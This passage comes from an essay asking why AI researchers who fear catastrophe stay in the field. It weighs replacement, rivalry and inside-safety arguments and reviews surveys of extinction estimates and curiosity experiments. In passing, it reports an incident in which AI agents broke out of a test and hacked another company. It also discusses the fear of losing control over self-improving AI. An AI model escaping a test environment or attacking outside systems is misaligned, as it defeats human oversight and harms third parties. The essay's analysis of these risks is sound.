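Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 10,000 researchers together create a 10 percent risk that AI kills everyone, and that each is responsible for an equal share. Each share is then 1 in 100,000.

One researcher is considering leaving. If her company has a 90 percent chance of replacing her with an equally dangerous colleague, her leaving removes on average only a tenth of her share of the risk, and the total risk falls by 1 in a million. In a world of about 8.3 billion people, that is still a large reduction, of about 8,300 expected deaths.

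But she may also do safety work that nobody else would do. If she stays, that work has to lower the total risk by 1 in a million to make up for her presence. Since the total is 10 percent, it has to remove one part in 100,000 of it. The result changes with the chance of replacement:

| Chance that she is replaced | Fall in total risk if she leaves | Expected deaths avoided | Part of the total risk her safety work must remove |
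| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200,000 | 41,500 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,300 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 830 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the company is certain to replace her, leaving achieves nothing directly, and any useful safety work justifies staying. If she is like George, leaving does harm. For example, if the chance of replacement is still 0.9 but the replacement would be 1.2 times as dangerous as she is, her leaving raises the risk by 8 in 10 million, or about 6,600 expected deaths.

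The table favors staying because it assumes that her replacement would do none of her safety work. If he would do all of it, then leaving removes her good and her harm in the same proportion. Her safety work then has to remove one part in 10,000 of the total risk, which is her own share of it, whether the chance of replacement is 0.5 or 0.99. She cannot assume that someone else would do the damage but nobody else would do the good, unless she has some reason to think that safety researchers are scarcer.

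The researcher could never tell whether she had met this target, because nobody can measure whether a year's work removed one part in 100,000 of a risk whose size is itself a guess. She will have to rely on her own impression of how useful she is, and most people are not good at judging that.

The example also omits factors that could matter more than those it includes. It ignores the benefits of AI and assumes that everyone contributes equally to the risk, although a few people who design the most capable models probably add far more than someone who maintains the payroll software. If 100 of the 10,000 were responsible for half of the risk, each would have a share of 1 in 2,000. With the same 0.9 chance of replacement, one of them leaving would avoid about 415,000 expected deaths. These people are presumably also the hardest to replace.

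It also ignores a resignation's effects on other people. If a resignation persuaded companies or governments to reduce the total risk by even one part in 1,000, it would do a hundred times as much good as the researcher's absence. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon accepted that his leaving would not by itself slow the race, though this is not in his seven posts. But paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of his first post within five days. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Most people who leave get no attention, so Coxon's case is weak evidence of what the next person should expect.

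It is also unclear what all those views achieved. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* credits Coxon with setting off a debate in which the leaders of rival companies agreed within days that it was time to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But Amodei had already signed a public letter about pacing AI development in July, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training before Coxon resigned. Paddo thinks that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing and that his agreement changed nothing. That seems too harsh a judgement after five days.

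### Rivals will build it anyway

A company can also use the replacement argument, reasoning that if Anthropic stopped, for example, OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory would build the same thing, perhaps with less care. Coxon attributed this reasoning to his colleagues, and Marks described it too. Rotblat had justified working on the atomic bomb in the same way, with Germany as the rival. Germany turned out not to be close to a bomb, though the physicists who later feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb were right about their rival.

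It may be good that an employee's company is in the race, but that is a reason for her to stay only if the company would do worse without her. If it could easily replace her, it can remain the responsible competitor after she leaves. She therefore can't rely heavily on both the rivals argument and her own replaceability.

Whether a careful company should race depends on how much more careful it is than its rivals and how much it makes them hurry. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful company wins and 20 percent if its careless rival does, and each is equally likely to win. The average risk is then 15 percent, and it rises to 20 percent if the careful company drops out. But if the competition makes both companies cut corners, adding six percentage points whoever wins, the average risk is 21 percent, and the careful company would do better to drop out.

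Staff at an AI company are also poorly placed to judge whether theirs is the careful one. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto mocks the industry for this with a history, simplified for effect, in which xAI's founders wanted to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic's wanted to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI's wanted to stop DeepMind. At most one company can be the most responsible, but people at several of them seem to believe it is theirs. Coxon told Axios that the industry is sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that people can use this paranoia to justify pushing ahead regardless.

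The same argument is popular among people who are not worried about extinction. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes industry leaders who oppose slowing down because they want the most powerful models to be controlled by the United States and based on American values. They worry about what a rival would do with an AI that works as intended. People who expect to lose control of the AI altogether have less reason to care whose values it started with.

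*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, proposed a way out of the AI race that did not require anyone to drop out first. It said that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to control how fast automated AI development moves. Nolan later put the number of signatories at more than 1,300.

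The letter's signatories asked for less than some reports suggest. They wanted the option to pause but did not call for a pause, and they made no promises about what they would do in the meantime. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, so a junior researcher probably risked little by signing. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in his own comment, saying that going slower would give people much-needed time, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

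A public letter can still change what people know about each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. A researcher may be willing to quit if enough people at other companies do the same, but she will stay if she thinks she is alone, even if thousands of others are staying for the same reason. The letter would have helped more if the signatories had also said what they would do once others agreed, such as stop working on self-improving AI if three-quarters of their counterparts at other companies did.

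Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discusses a game-theory analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia, which suggests that rival AI companies can slow down if they have enough trust and transparency. Each can partly substitute for the other, since a company that can see what its competitor is training doesn't have to rely on the competitor's word. Coxon was fairly hopeful about agreements between American companies, but less hopeful about preventing a global race. He thought such agreements had been made more viable by incidents like the Hugging Face attack in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company.

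Irving thinks that the companies are "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem", and that they could stop on their own. If he's right, an agreement would be useful, but the lack of one doesn't excuse continuing. He has a point about short delays, since a company that holds back a release for a month to finish its safety tests probably won't give a careless competitor control over how the technology develops. Stopping for years is harder to judge, because the result depends on how close the competitors are and whether they would slow down too or use the time to get ahead.

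The rivals argument works only if a competitor would build the same thing about as soon, would handle it clearly worse, and would not slow down if the other side did. Even then it justifies only keeping up with the competitor, so a company that is well ahead and still accelerating needs a different reason.

### Making it safer from inside

Nanda says his work directly reduces the risk. Unlike the appeal to rivals or replacements, this is a reason for him in particular to stay. It is also compatible with his remark that Google DeepMind would carry on without him, because the company could easily keep building models after losing someone who studies how they work, but might understand them less well.

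Part of the case for working inside AI companies is access to models before release. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* compares building AI to building a spacecraft, which engineers can study from afar but can't really test without going to space. Safety researchers outside the companies may have to wait until a model's release to examine it, when it may be too late to change much. In an older example of a safety check from inside, Bethe, who understood the atomic bomb project because he was working on it, calculated that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

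The comparison with spacecraft can also count against the argument. Testing a spacecraft with a crew endangers a few volunteers, whereas testing a superintelligent AI might endanger everyone, and most people have not volunteered.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay about the AI companies, lists several ways in which safety work inside them might backfire. Techniques for inspecting and steering a model can also make it a better product. Researchers who investigate whether a model could do something dangerous may give colleagues the idea of building one that can. Commercial pressure may also change how the company uses safety research after the researcher has joined. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably would reduce some accidents but also bring in customers whose money pays for the next model. The balance of benefit and harm will differ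 between projects. A better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users probably helps safety more than sales, while a better way to make it follow instructions may help sales more.

Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that before she left in 2024 the organisation was becoming more siloed and it was getting harder to shape the technology's direction. Interviewees in the Palisade videos said that AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. However, people who leave are more likely than those who stay to have been frustrated, and those who quietly influenced a company's decisions may not be free to talk about it.

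Wiblin is more optimistic about what insiders can achieve. He thinks that staff who object loudly, and who sometimes quit and speak up in public, have achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort involved. But he attributes much of their influence to the companies' fear of losing them. A safety researcher who makes it clear that she will never leave loses some of that influence. Anyone who stays for the sake of influence therefore has a reason to decide in advance what would make them leave.

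Staying can also weaken public understanding of the dangers. A researcher who wants to remain trusted inside a company may describe them more mildly to journalists than to friends, and Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers do this. If politicians then conclude that the experts are fairly relaxed, her caution has made outside help less likely. Hubinger's reply shows that someone working at Anthropic can, at least sometimes, be blunt in public about the risk and the lack of a plan.

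Some people join a company even though they believe its work is dangerous. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and its safety committee in the same week as Coxon's resignation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could die. He is better placed to act on that belief as a board member than as a researcher, since the board can overrule the people who want to go faster, but his case for being inside depends on whether it will.

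For most safety researchers, the case for staying depends on similar conditions. Their work has to reduce the risk by more than it adds to it by speeding up the technology or helping to sell it. Neither an outsider nor a replacement would have done the work equally well. And the company has to act on bad news. Bethe's calculation was valuable because his colleagues would presumably have called off the test if he had found that the atmosphere would burn. Marks says that researchers so far have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A safety researcher could ask what her company would do if she reported that these methods had stopped working, and whether it has ever responded that way before.

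Hardly any of this helps people whose job is to make models more capable, as Coxon's was. He could have argued that his work kept a relatively careful company in the lead, but he could not easily have said, as Nanda does, that it reduced the risk directly.

### The benefits outweigh the risk

*Pacing the Frontier* says that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". NDTV reports that Amodei promises a world without poverty or disease, though he puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 percent. Someone who believes in both the promise and the danger may think the research is worth the risk.

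Unlike the others, this argument doesn't treat the work as a regrettable necessity. In the invented example, a researcher who leaves reduces both the project's benefits and its risk. If she contributes the same share of each, the size of that share and how easily the company can replace her don't affect whether she should stay, because they change the benefits and the risk in the same proportion. She can ask whether the whole project is worth the risk. A 10 percent risk of death for 8.3 billion people comes to 830 million expected deaths, so the benefits would have to be worth at least that much.

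The benefits of AI might be large enough to justify the risk of building it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills all 8.3 billion people, which is 830 million deaths in expectation. If AI would eventually save 10 million lives a year, it would make up for those deaths in 83 years, and it could have many other benefits. But this compares building AI now with never building it, a choice hardly anyone faces. People who want to slow down mostly hope to get the same benefits later at a lower risk. With these figures, a delay that removed a tenth of the risk would save 83 million lives in expectation, so it would be worth waiting about eight years for it. The benefits therefore justify racing only if a delay would do little to reduce the risk, or if the risk is much smaller than 10 percent.

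Many people think the chance of extinction is much smaller than 10%. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times article point out that people prevented most predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug, by noticing the problem and fixing it. They also expect that even a very powerful AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easier to stop. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 830,000 instead of 830 million. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, a delay of more than a month would then cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the risk entirely.

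She can then stay with a clear conscience, provided her estimate is reasonable. The record of past problems is only partly reassuring. Engineers fixed the Y2K bug because they knew exactly what was wrong and had a deadline, whereas Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, told Palisade it was "anybody's guess" whether people would cure cancer, lose every job or all die. If he is right about how little anyone knows, a confident estimate of either 1 in 10,000 or 50 percent needs a very good argument.

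Even if the estimate is favourable, there is still the question of who may accept the gamble. A patient with a fatal illness may choose an operation that kills one patient in ten, but a surgeon may not perform it without the patient's consent. AI researchers would face the same danger as everyone else, but they would also get salaries, shares and the pleasure of discovery. A farmer in Malawi would face that danger without those rewards, and nobody has asked for his consent. NDTV's article suggests that the decision deserves a more democratic process, and Coxon similarly wrote that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack". A researcher who is sure that the benefits outweigh the risk has less to fear from such a process than most, since she should expect to persuade people.

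## What surveys show about AI researchers who fear catastrophe

The people in Palisade's videos gave both their estimates and their reasons for staying, but twelve volunteers can't show how common either is. Surveys of thousands of researchers are good evidence that many people who work on AI see a real chance of catastrophe, but they provide little evidence about why these people keep working on it.

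### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2023 survey. That October, they wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 answered.

Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability of future advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the second, they estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

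| Version of the question, 2023 | Respondents | Median estimate | Share giving at least 10 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 1,321 | 5 percent | 47 percent |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10 percent | 51 percent |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5 percent | 41 percent |

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that estimates on the general version of the question ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

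*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, reports the latest wave, from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the surveyors emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, or about 10 percent. They analysed 1,580 of them after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the general version of the question, the median was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

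The median on the general version doubled in fourteen months, but opinion probably didn't change dramatically. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few of them change their answers. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents had already answered 10 percent or higher, so another 3 percent would have been enough. Across the three versions, the share answering 10 percent or higher rose from about 47 to 51 percent, and the mean on the general version rose by only two points.

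Worry has also not risen steadily. All respondents answered a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of very advanced AI would be, and the share who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023.

### Why a high estimate need not mean a wish to stop

AI Impacts also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 34 percent chose faster progress, 29 percent the current speed and 34 percent slower progress. The share who chose "much slower" rose only from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent in 2024.

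About half of the respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, but only about a third preferred slower progress. Even if everyone in that third was also in the worried half, about one respondent in six would be worried and still not prefer slower progress. The true share is probably larger, since some people presumably want AI to slow down for other reasons, such as unemployment.

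The surveyors asked respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so fear that a slowdown would help a careless competitor can't explain these answers. But rivalry may explain why some of the researchers who would prefer slower progress keep working.

Many respondents were also optimistic about AI overall. For the separate question on long-run effects, they assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100 percent among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A researcher who gave 70 percent to good outcomes, 20 percent to neutral ones and 10 percent to extinction would be in this group. Of these optimists, 48 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5 percent,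 so about a third of all respondents were optimistic overall but also saw at least a 1 in 20 chance of something like extinction.

Researchers support more safety research much more widely than a slowdown. In the latest wave, 72 percent wanted society to give safety research higher priority. Many may believe that AI is dangerous, that the danger can be reduced, and that AI work should continue in the meantime. In 2023, 55 percent also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

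Opinion may have changed since December 2024, well before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40 percent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5 percent expected AI's long-run effect to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping. This may be the same poll, with those who would stop altogether included in the figure. Even a random sample of 103 people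 could easily be off by nine points, so this poll can't show whether the wish to slow down has grown.

### Who answered, and who did not

Nine out of ten people AI Impacts invited to the latest wave did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate how common worry is. If people with estimates below 10 percent were half as likely to respond as those with higher ones, the true share giving at least 10 percent would be 34 percent, not 51. If they were a quarter as likely, it would be about 21 percent, which is still a large minority.

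Self-selection can have a big effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event almost the same question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. The two groups differed in other ways, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. But a survey that relied on enthusiasts to share it could clearly get very high numbers.

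AI Impacts tried to avoid this by writing to each researcher individually. Its methods *FAQ* explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that the project paid respondents, typically $50, so that people without strong feelings would take part. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. The FAQ also argues that the 2023 survey's 15 percent response rate is normal or good for a survey sent to about 20,000 people.

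The best reply to the objection that worried researchers were more likely to take the survey comes from respondents who had barely thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. In 2023, the median estimate of catastrophe among those who answered "very little" or "a little" was also 5 percent. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about extinction, so worried volunteers cannot have produced that median on their own.

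Some people declined the survey because of their views. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined after reading the questions because many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. AI Impacts replies that only about 15 percent of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. In 2024 it also gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or less attention to other problems. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common such refusals are.

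Surveys of AI researchers could also be biased toward optimism, because people who expect AI to go badly may avoid the field, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. Some groups that responded less often were also more worried. In 2023, for example, people who had done their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to take part, and the median answers of those who did were higher.

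A more important gap for understanding people like Coxon or Hubinger is that the survey probably includes too few of their colleagues. According to Portfolio, the surveyors think staff at frontier AI companies are under-represented because these companies publish less and less at the conferences where the survey finds its names. When AI Impacts compared industry with universities in 2023, both groups had medians of at least 5 percent. But "industry" includes people who, for example, improve delivery routes for a supermarket, and their estimates are weak evidence of what the people building the most capable models think.

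### How much the numbers mean

Dietterich also objected to the framing. Asking people how likely AI is to cause extinction suggests that it might, and some will give a probability for something they had never considered. AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by asking several versions of its main questions, and the answers are not always consistent.

In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 10 percent for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI, but only 5 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI in any way. The first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. Different people answered the two questions, and chance might explain the gap, since 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent on the first question and 47 percent did on the second. But a specific story about how things go wrong may also make the danger easier to imagine.

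Wording matters far more when researchers forecast dates. In the latest wave, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the surveyors asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 56 years to be able to do every job. This inconsistency makes it hard to tell whether researchers feel safe because the danger seems distant, as Hinton may have in 2015.

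People may also be bad at expressing small probabilities. Someone who thinks catastrophe is extremely unlikely may write 5 percent because it looks like a small number. The AI Impacts FAQ discusses a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues that supports this. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower.

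The FAQ answers that someone who means a tiny fraction of 1 percent would write 0 or 1, not 5, and that many respondents wrote much larger numbers. It adds that the lightning effect has appeared only once, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This is a good answer to the charge that 5 percent is a clumsy way of writing zero, but it is less convincing as a defence of the exact figures, because an estimate that depends so much on the form of the question may not be a settled belief. Grace's project itself treats the numbers as rough. They are more useful as evidence that most researchers are not confident that AI is safe than as inputs for calculating expected deaths.

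Other surveys with different questions have generally found lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 percent. The tournament's estimates should be lower because extinction by 2100 is a narrower event than extinction or permanent loss of power at any time. AI Impacts says it does not know how much of its respondents' probability is for literal extinction, and some respondents described quite different disasters in their written comments.

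### The survey in which 3 percent named existential risk

In summer 2024 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" reflected what researchers think (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Portfolio reports that only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answers, "Our survey suggests not".

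The 3 percent figure can't support that conclusion on its own, because naming a main concern is different from estimating a probability. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still name misinformation as her main concern because she sees it every day.

AI Impacts' own results fit this. In its latest survey, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46 and 43 percent said the same of two scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals. Those last two shares are far higher than 3 percent because respondents only had to rate dangers that the survey named.

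AI Impacts also criticises the London survey's methods. The survey's response rate was 4 percent, the London team chose whom to invite in a way that outsiders can't check, and it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. These are reasonable complaints, though the London team had earlier questioned AI Impacts' own results. Better methods would probably not have closed the gap between 3 and 51 percent, because the questions were so different.

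The 3 percent may be more useful for understanding restraint than beliefs. A danger that rarely comes to mind is unlikely to stop anyone from working on a problem they enjoy. Some researchers who tell AI Impacts that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent may have first thought about it when they read the question. It would be misleading to say that these researchers fear catastrophe but work on AI anyway, because they have never weighed one against the other. Wilson and Feynman said something similar happened at Los Alamos, where it did not occur to them to reconsider their work.

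### Researchers closer to the danger

Severin Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), whose title uses the slang term for an estimated probability of catastrophe. He found that many experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. If he is right, some researchers are unworried because they do not know the arguments, rather than because they have found a flaw in them.

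Reading more might not change their minds. AI Impacts found that people who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave only somewhat higher estimates than people who had not. Even that difference may arise because worried people read more about the subject. But a researcher can think about AI and society for years without coming across the technical arguments Field had in mind.

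Field later interviewed people much closer to frontier AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The worry is that AI systems that improve AI could speed up progress so much that people would lose track of it. The interviewees most often raised the concerns that a few people could gain too much power and that rapid progress could happen out of public view. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were.

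Some of these researchers therefore fear what their employers are trying to build. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay on what he learned from the interviews, Field (2026) writes that making AI better at programming and AI research is increasingly a top priority at the leading companies. A physicist who disliked the hydrogen bomb in 1950 could go back to studying mesons without leaving his university, but a company researcher who fears automated AI research may sit next to colleagues who are working on it.

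Still, the figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all researchers, because the sample is small and the interviewers looked for leading researchers rather than typical ones. The figure also combines academics, people who work on automation and people who study its dangers. Those in the last group can call automated AI research an urgent risk without contradicting their own work, since they are trying to make it safer.

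### The missing question about motives

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list choice of employment among the ways machine learning researchers influence how AI develops, and say that this group's attitudes are not well understood. But none of the surveys above appears to have asked the same people how likely they think a catastrophe is, what kind of work they do and why they continue. AI Impacts has asked respondents how likely they think a catastrophe is and which area of AI they have worked in longest. Palisade's interviews cover all three subjects, but only for a few people.

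The surveys show that some researchers who fear catastrophe work on AI anyway, but not whether curiosity or anything else makes them do so. Two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent could give AI Impacts identical answers, even if one stays because the problem fascinates her and the other because he has a mortgage.

The surveys also miss many of the people who stopped. AI Impacts invites researchers who have published recently, so someone who left the field out of fear five years ago will not be invited. If a hundred people once shared a high estimate of the risk and sixty of them left, a survey would reach only the forty who stayed, and it would look as if fear had no effect. Working on AI may also lead people to lower their estimates, which would leave fewer worried researchers for the survey to find.

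A better study would start with everyone who worked on frontier models on a particular date, including those who have since left. An independent body would have to run it and keep individual answers from employers. Respondents would first describe their work, what they would miss if they stopped, why they took the job and why they still do it. They would then estimate the chance of catastrophe, answering a question in AI Impacts' wording so that the results could be compared. They would also estimate how soon their employer could replace them and how soon a rival would build the same thing. Half of them should instead get the catastrophe question first, in case giving a high number makes people look for more respectable reasons for doing the work.

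Suppose that 45 percent of researchers with low estimates say they stay mainly because the work interests them, against 55 percent of those with high estimates. Such a study would need about 390 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. At AI Impacts' latest response rate, it would have to invite about 7,800 researchers, which may be more than the frontier companies have working on their models. It would therefore need a much higher response rate, and probably the companies' help.

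Since stated reasons can be rationalizations, the study should also have respondents choose between pairs of hypothetical jobs that differ in pay, danger, how interesting the problem is, and whether rival companies have agreed to stop. Enough of these choices would show how much extra pay a researcher would need to leave a fascinating but dangerous problem for a dull, safe one. If people with high estimates of the risk of catastrophe needed as much extra pay as everyone else, their fear would be having little effect on that choice.

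The study could test whether the job changes the belief by questioning applicants to frontier companies before they learn whether they have been hired, and again a year later. The best comparison would be between applicants who narrowly got an offer and those who narrowly missed one, since they should be similar in most other respects. If only the new employees lowered their estimates of the risk, the job would probably be the cause, although they might also have learned something reassuring inside the company. If their estimates remained high, their answers about the imaginary jobs would help explain why they stayed. Researchers who would turn down safer but duller work at the same pay may well be staying out of curiosity, but those who would leave once rivals agreed to stop probably are not.

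## What experiments show about curiosity and self-justification

The surveys do not establish why researchers who fear a catastrophe keep working on AI, and the researchers' own explanations may be mistaken. Some psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people will accept harm just to find something out. Others have studied how people come to believe what suits them and how they avoid feeling guilty about what they do. Hardly any of this work involved scientists doing dangerous research, so applying it to them requires care.

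### Curiosity as a gap in knowledge

The best-known theory of curiosity comes from the economist George Loewenstein, who described it in *The psychology of curiosity* (1994) as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in what they know. Someone who has never heard a quiz question is not bothered by not knowing the answer. Once they hear the question, they start to feel the lack of an answer, a bit like hunger. Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity can be intense but short-lived, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why satisfying it is often disappointing.

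*The demand for and avoidance of information*, which builds on his theory, defines these gaps as specific unanswered questions that capture attention. It adds that people seek answers to questions they like thinking about and avoid answers to questions they don't. A weapons designer could therefore be desperate to know whether a design will work but not want to know how many people it would kill.

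The theory fits some scientists' accounts of themselves. Hinton told Bostrom that the *prospect* of discovery was too sweet, as one would expect if the desire for an answer is stronger than the satisfaction of getting it. Teller's nine years on the hydrogen bomb fit less well, because curiosity as Loewenstein describes it does not last. But a long project contains many small questions, and each answer may raise another. The theory also leaves out part of what Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet", since an elegant design attracts people partly because it answers a question.

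### Pens that might give a shock

*The Pandora Effect* (2016), by the behavioural scientists Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan, reports four experiments on whether curiosity leads people to expose themselves to something unpleasant for no apparent benefit. In one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, 54 college students came to a laboratory and saw electric-shock pens supposedly left over from an earlier study.

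Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* describes an experiment in which researchers left students alone, one at a time, with a set of pens, half of which gave a shock when clicked. The researchers had told 27 students which pens were electrified, and told the other 27 only that some were. The students who did not know which pens gave shocks clicked more pens and got more shocks.

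The comparison between the groups is evidence about curiosity because only the students who had not been told had anything to find out. Students in either group might click pens out of boredom, and a few might enjoy the shocks. Hsee and Ruan found the same pattern when the unpleasant outcome was the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard or a photograph of a repulsive insect.

Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that people who faced uncertainty and acted to satisfy their curiosity felt worse overall than those who had known what to expect. Participants clicked less and felt better when the researchers first asked them to predict how they would feel about their choice (Medical Xpress, 2016). This is some support for the view that people act on curiosity before they use their judgement, because a short pause for judgement was enough to weaken the effect of curiosity.

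No independent team appears to have published an exact repeat of the pen experiment, and only about half of social and behavioural papers from those years hold up when other teams repeat the studies. But similar experiments have mostly had similar results. In *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023), 40 people watched coin flips that decided how much money they would win. They could wait for the result or accept a painful stimulus to learn it immediately, and some chose the pain even though knowing early gained them nothing. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* describes related experiments in which people gave up part of their winnings, paid small sums or made a physical effort for information they could not use.

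Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, ran four experiments with 254 people who were supposed to sit and think. Many of them gave themselves painful shocks, even when they could have chosen a mild shock or none. They often said they were curious, but they showed no clear preference for a shock of uncertain strength over one they could predict. A wish to resolve uncertainty should have led them to prefer the uncertain shock. Perhaps they were curious about what a strong shock feels like, which they couldn't learn just by knowing its strength.

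### Risking a shock to learn a magic trick

Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) studied how people weigh curiosity against a known risk in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*. Participants watched short films of magic tricks and rated from 1 to 7 how curious they were to learn the solution. They then saw a wheel of fortune showing their chance of losing, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and decided whether to gamble. A win earned them a token towards seeing how the trick worked, and a loss earned them one towards a longer electric shock at the end. For comparison, they also gambled for food after going at least two hours without eating.

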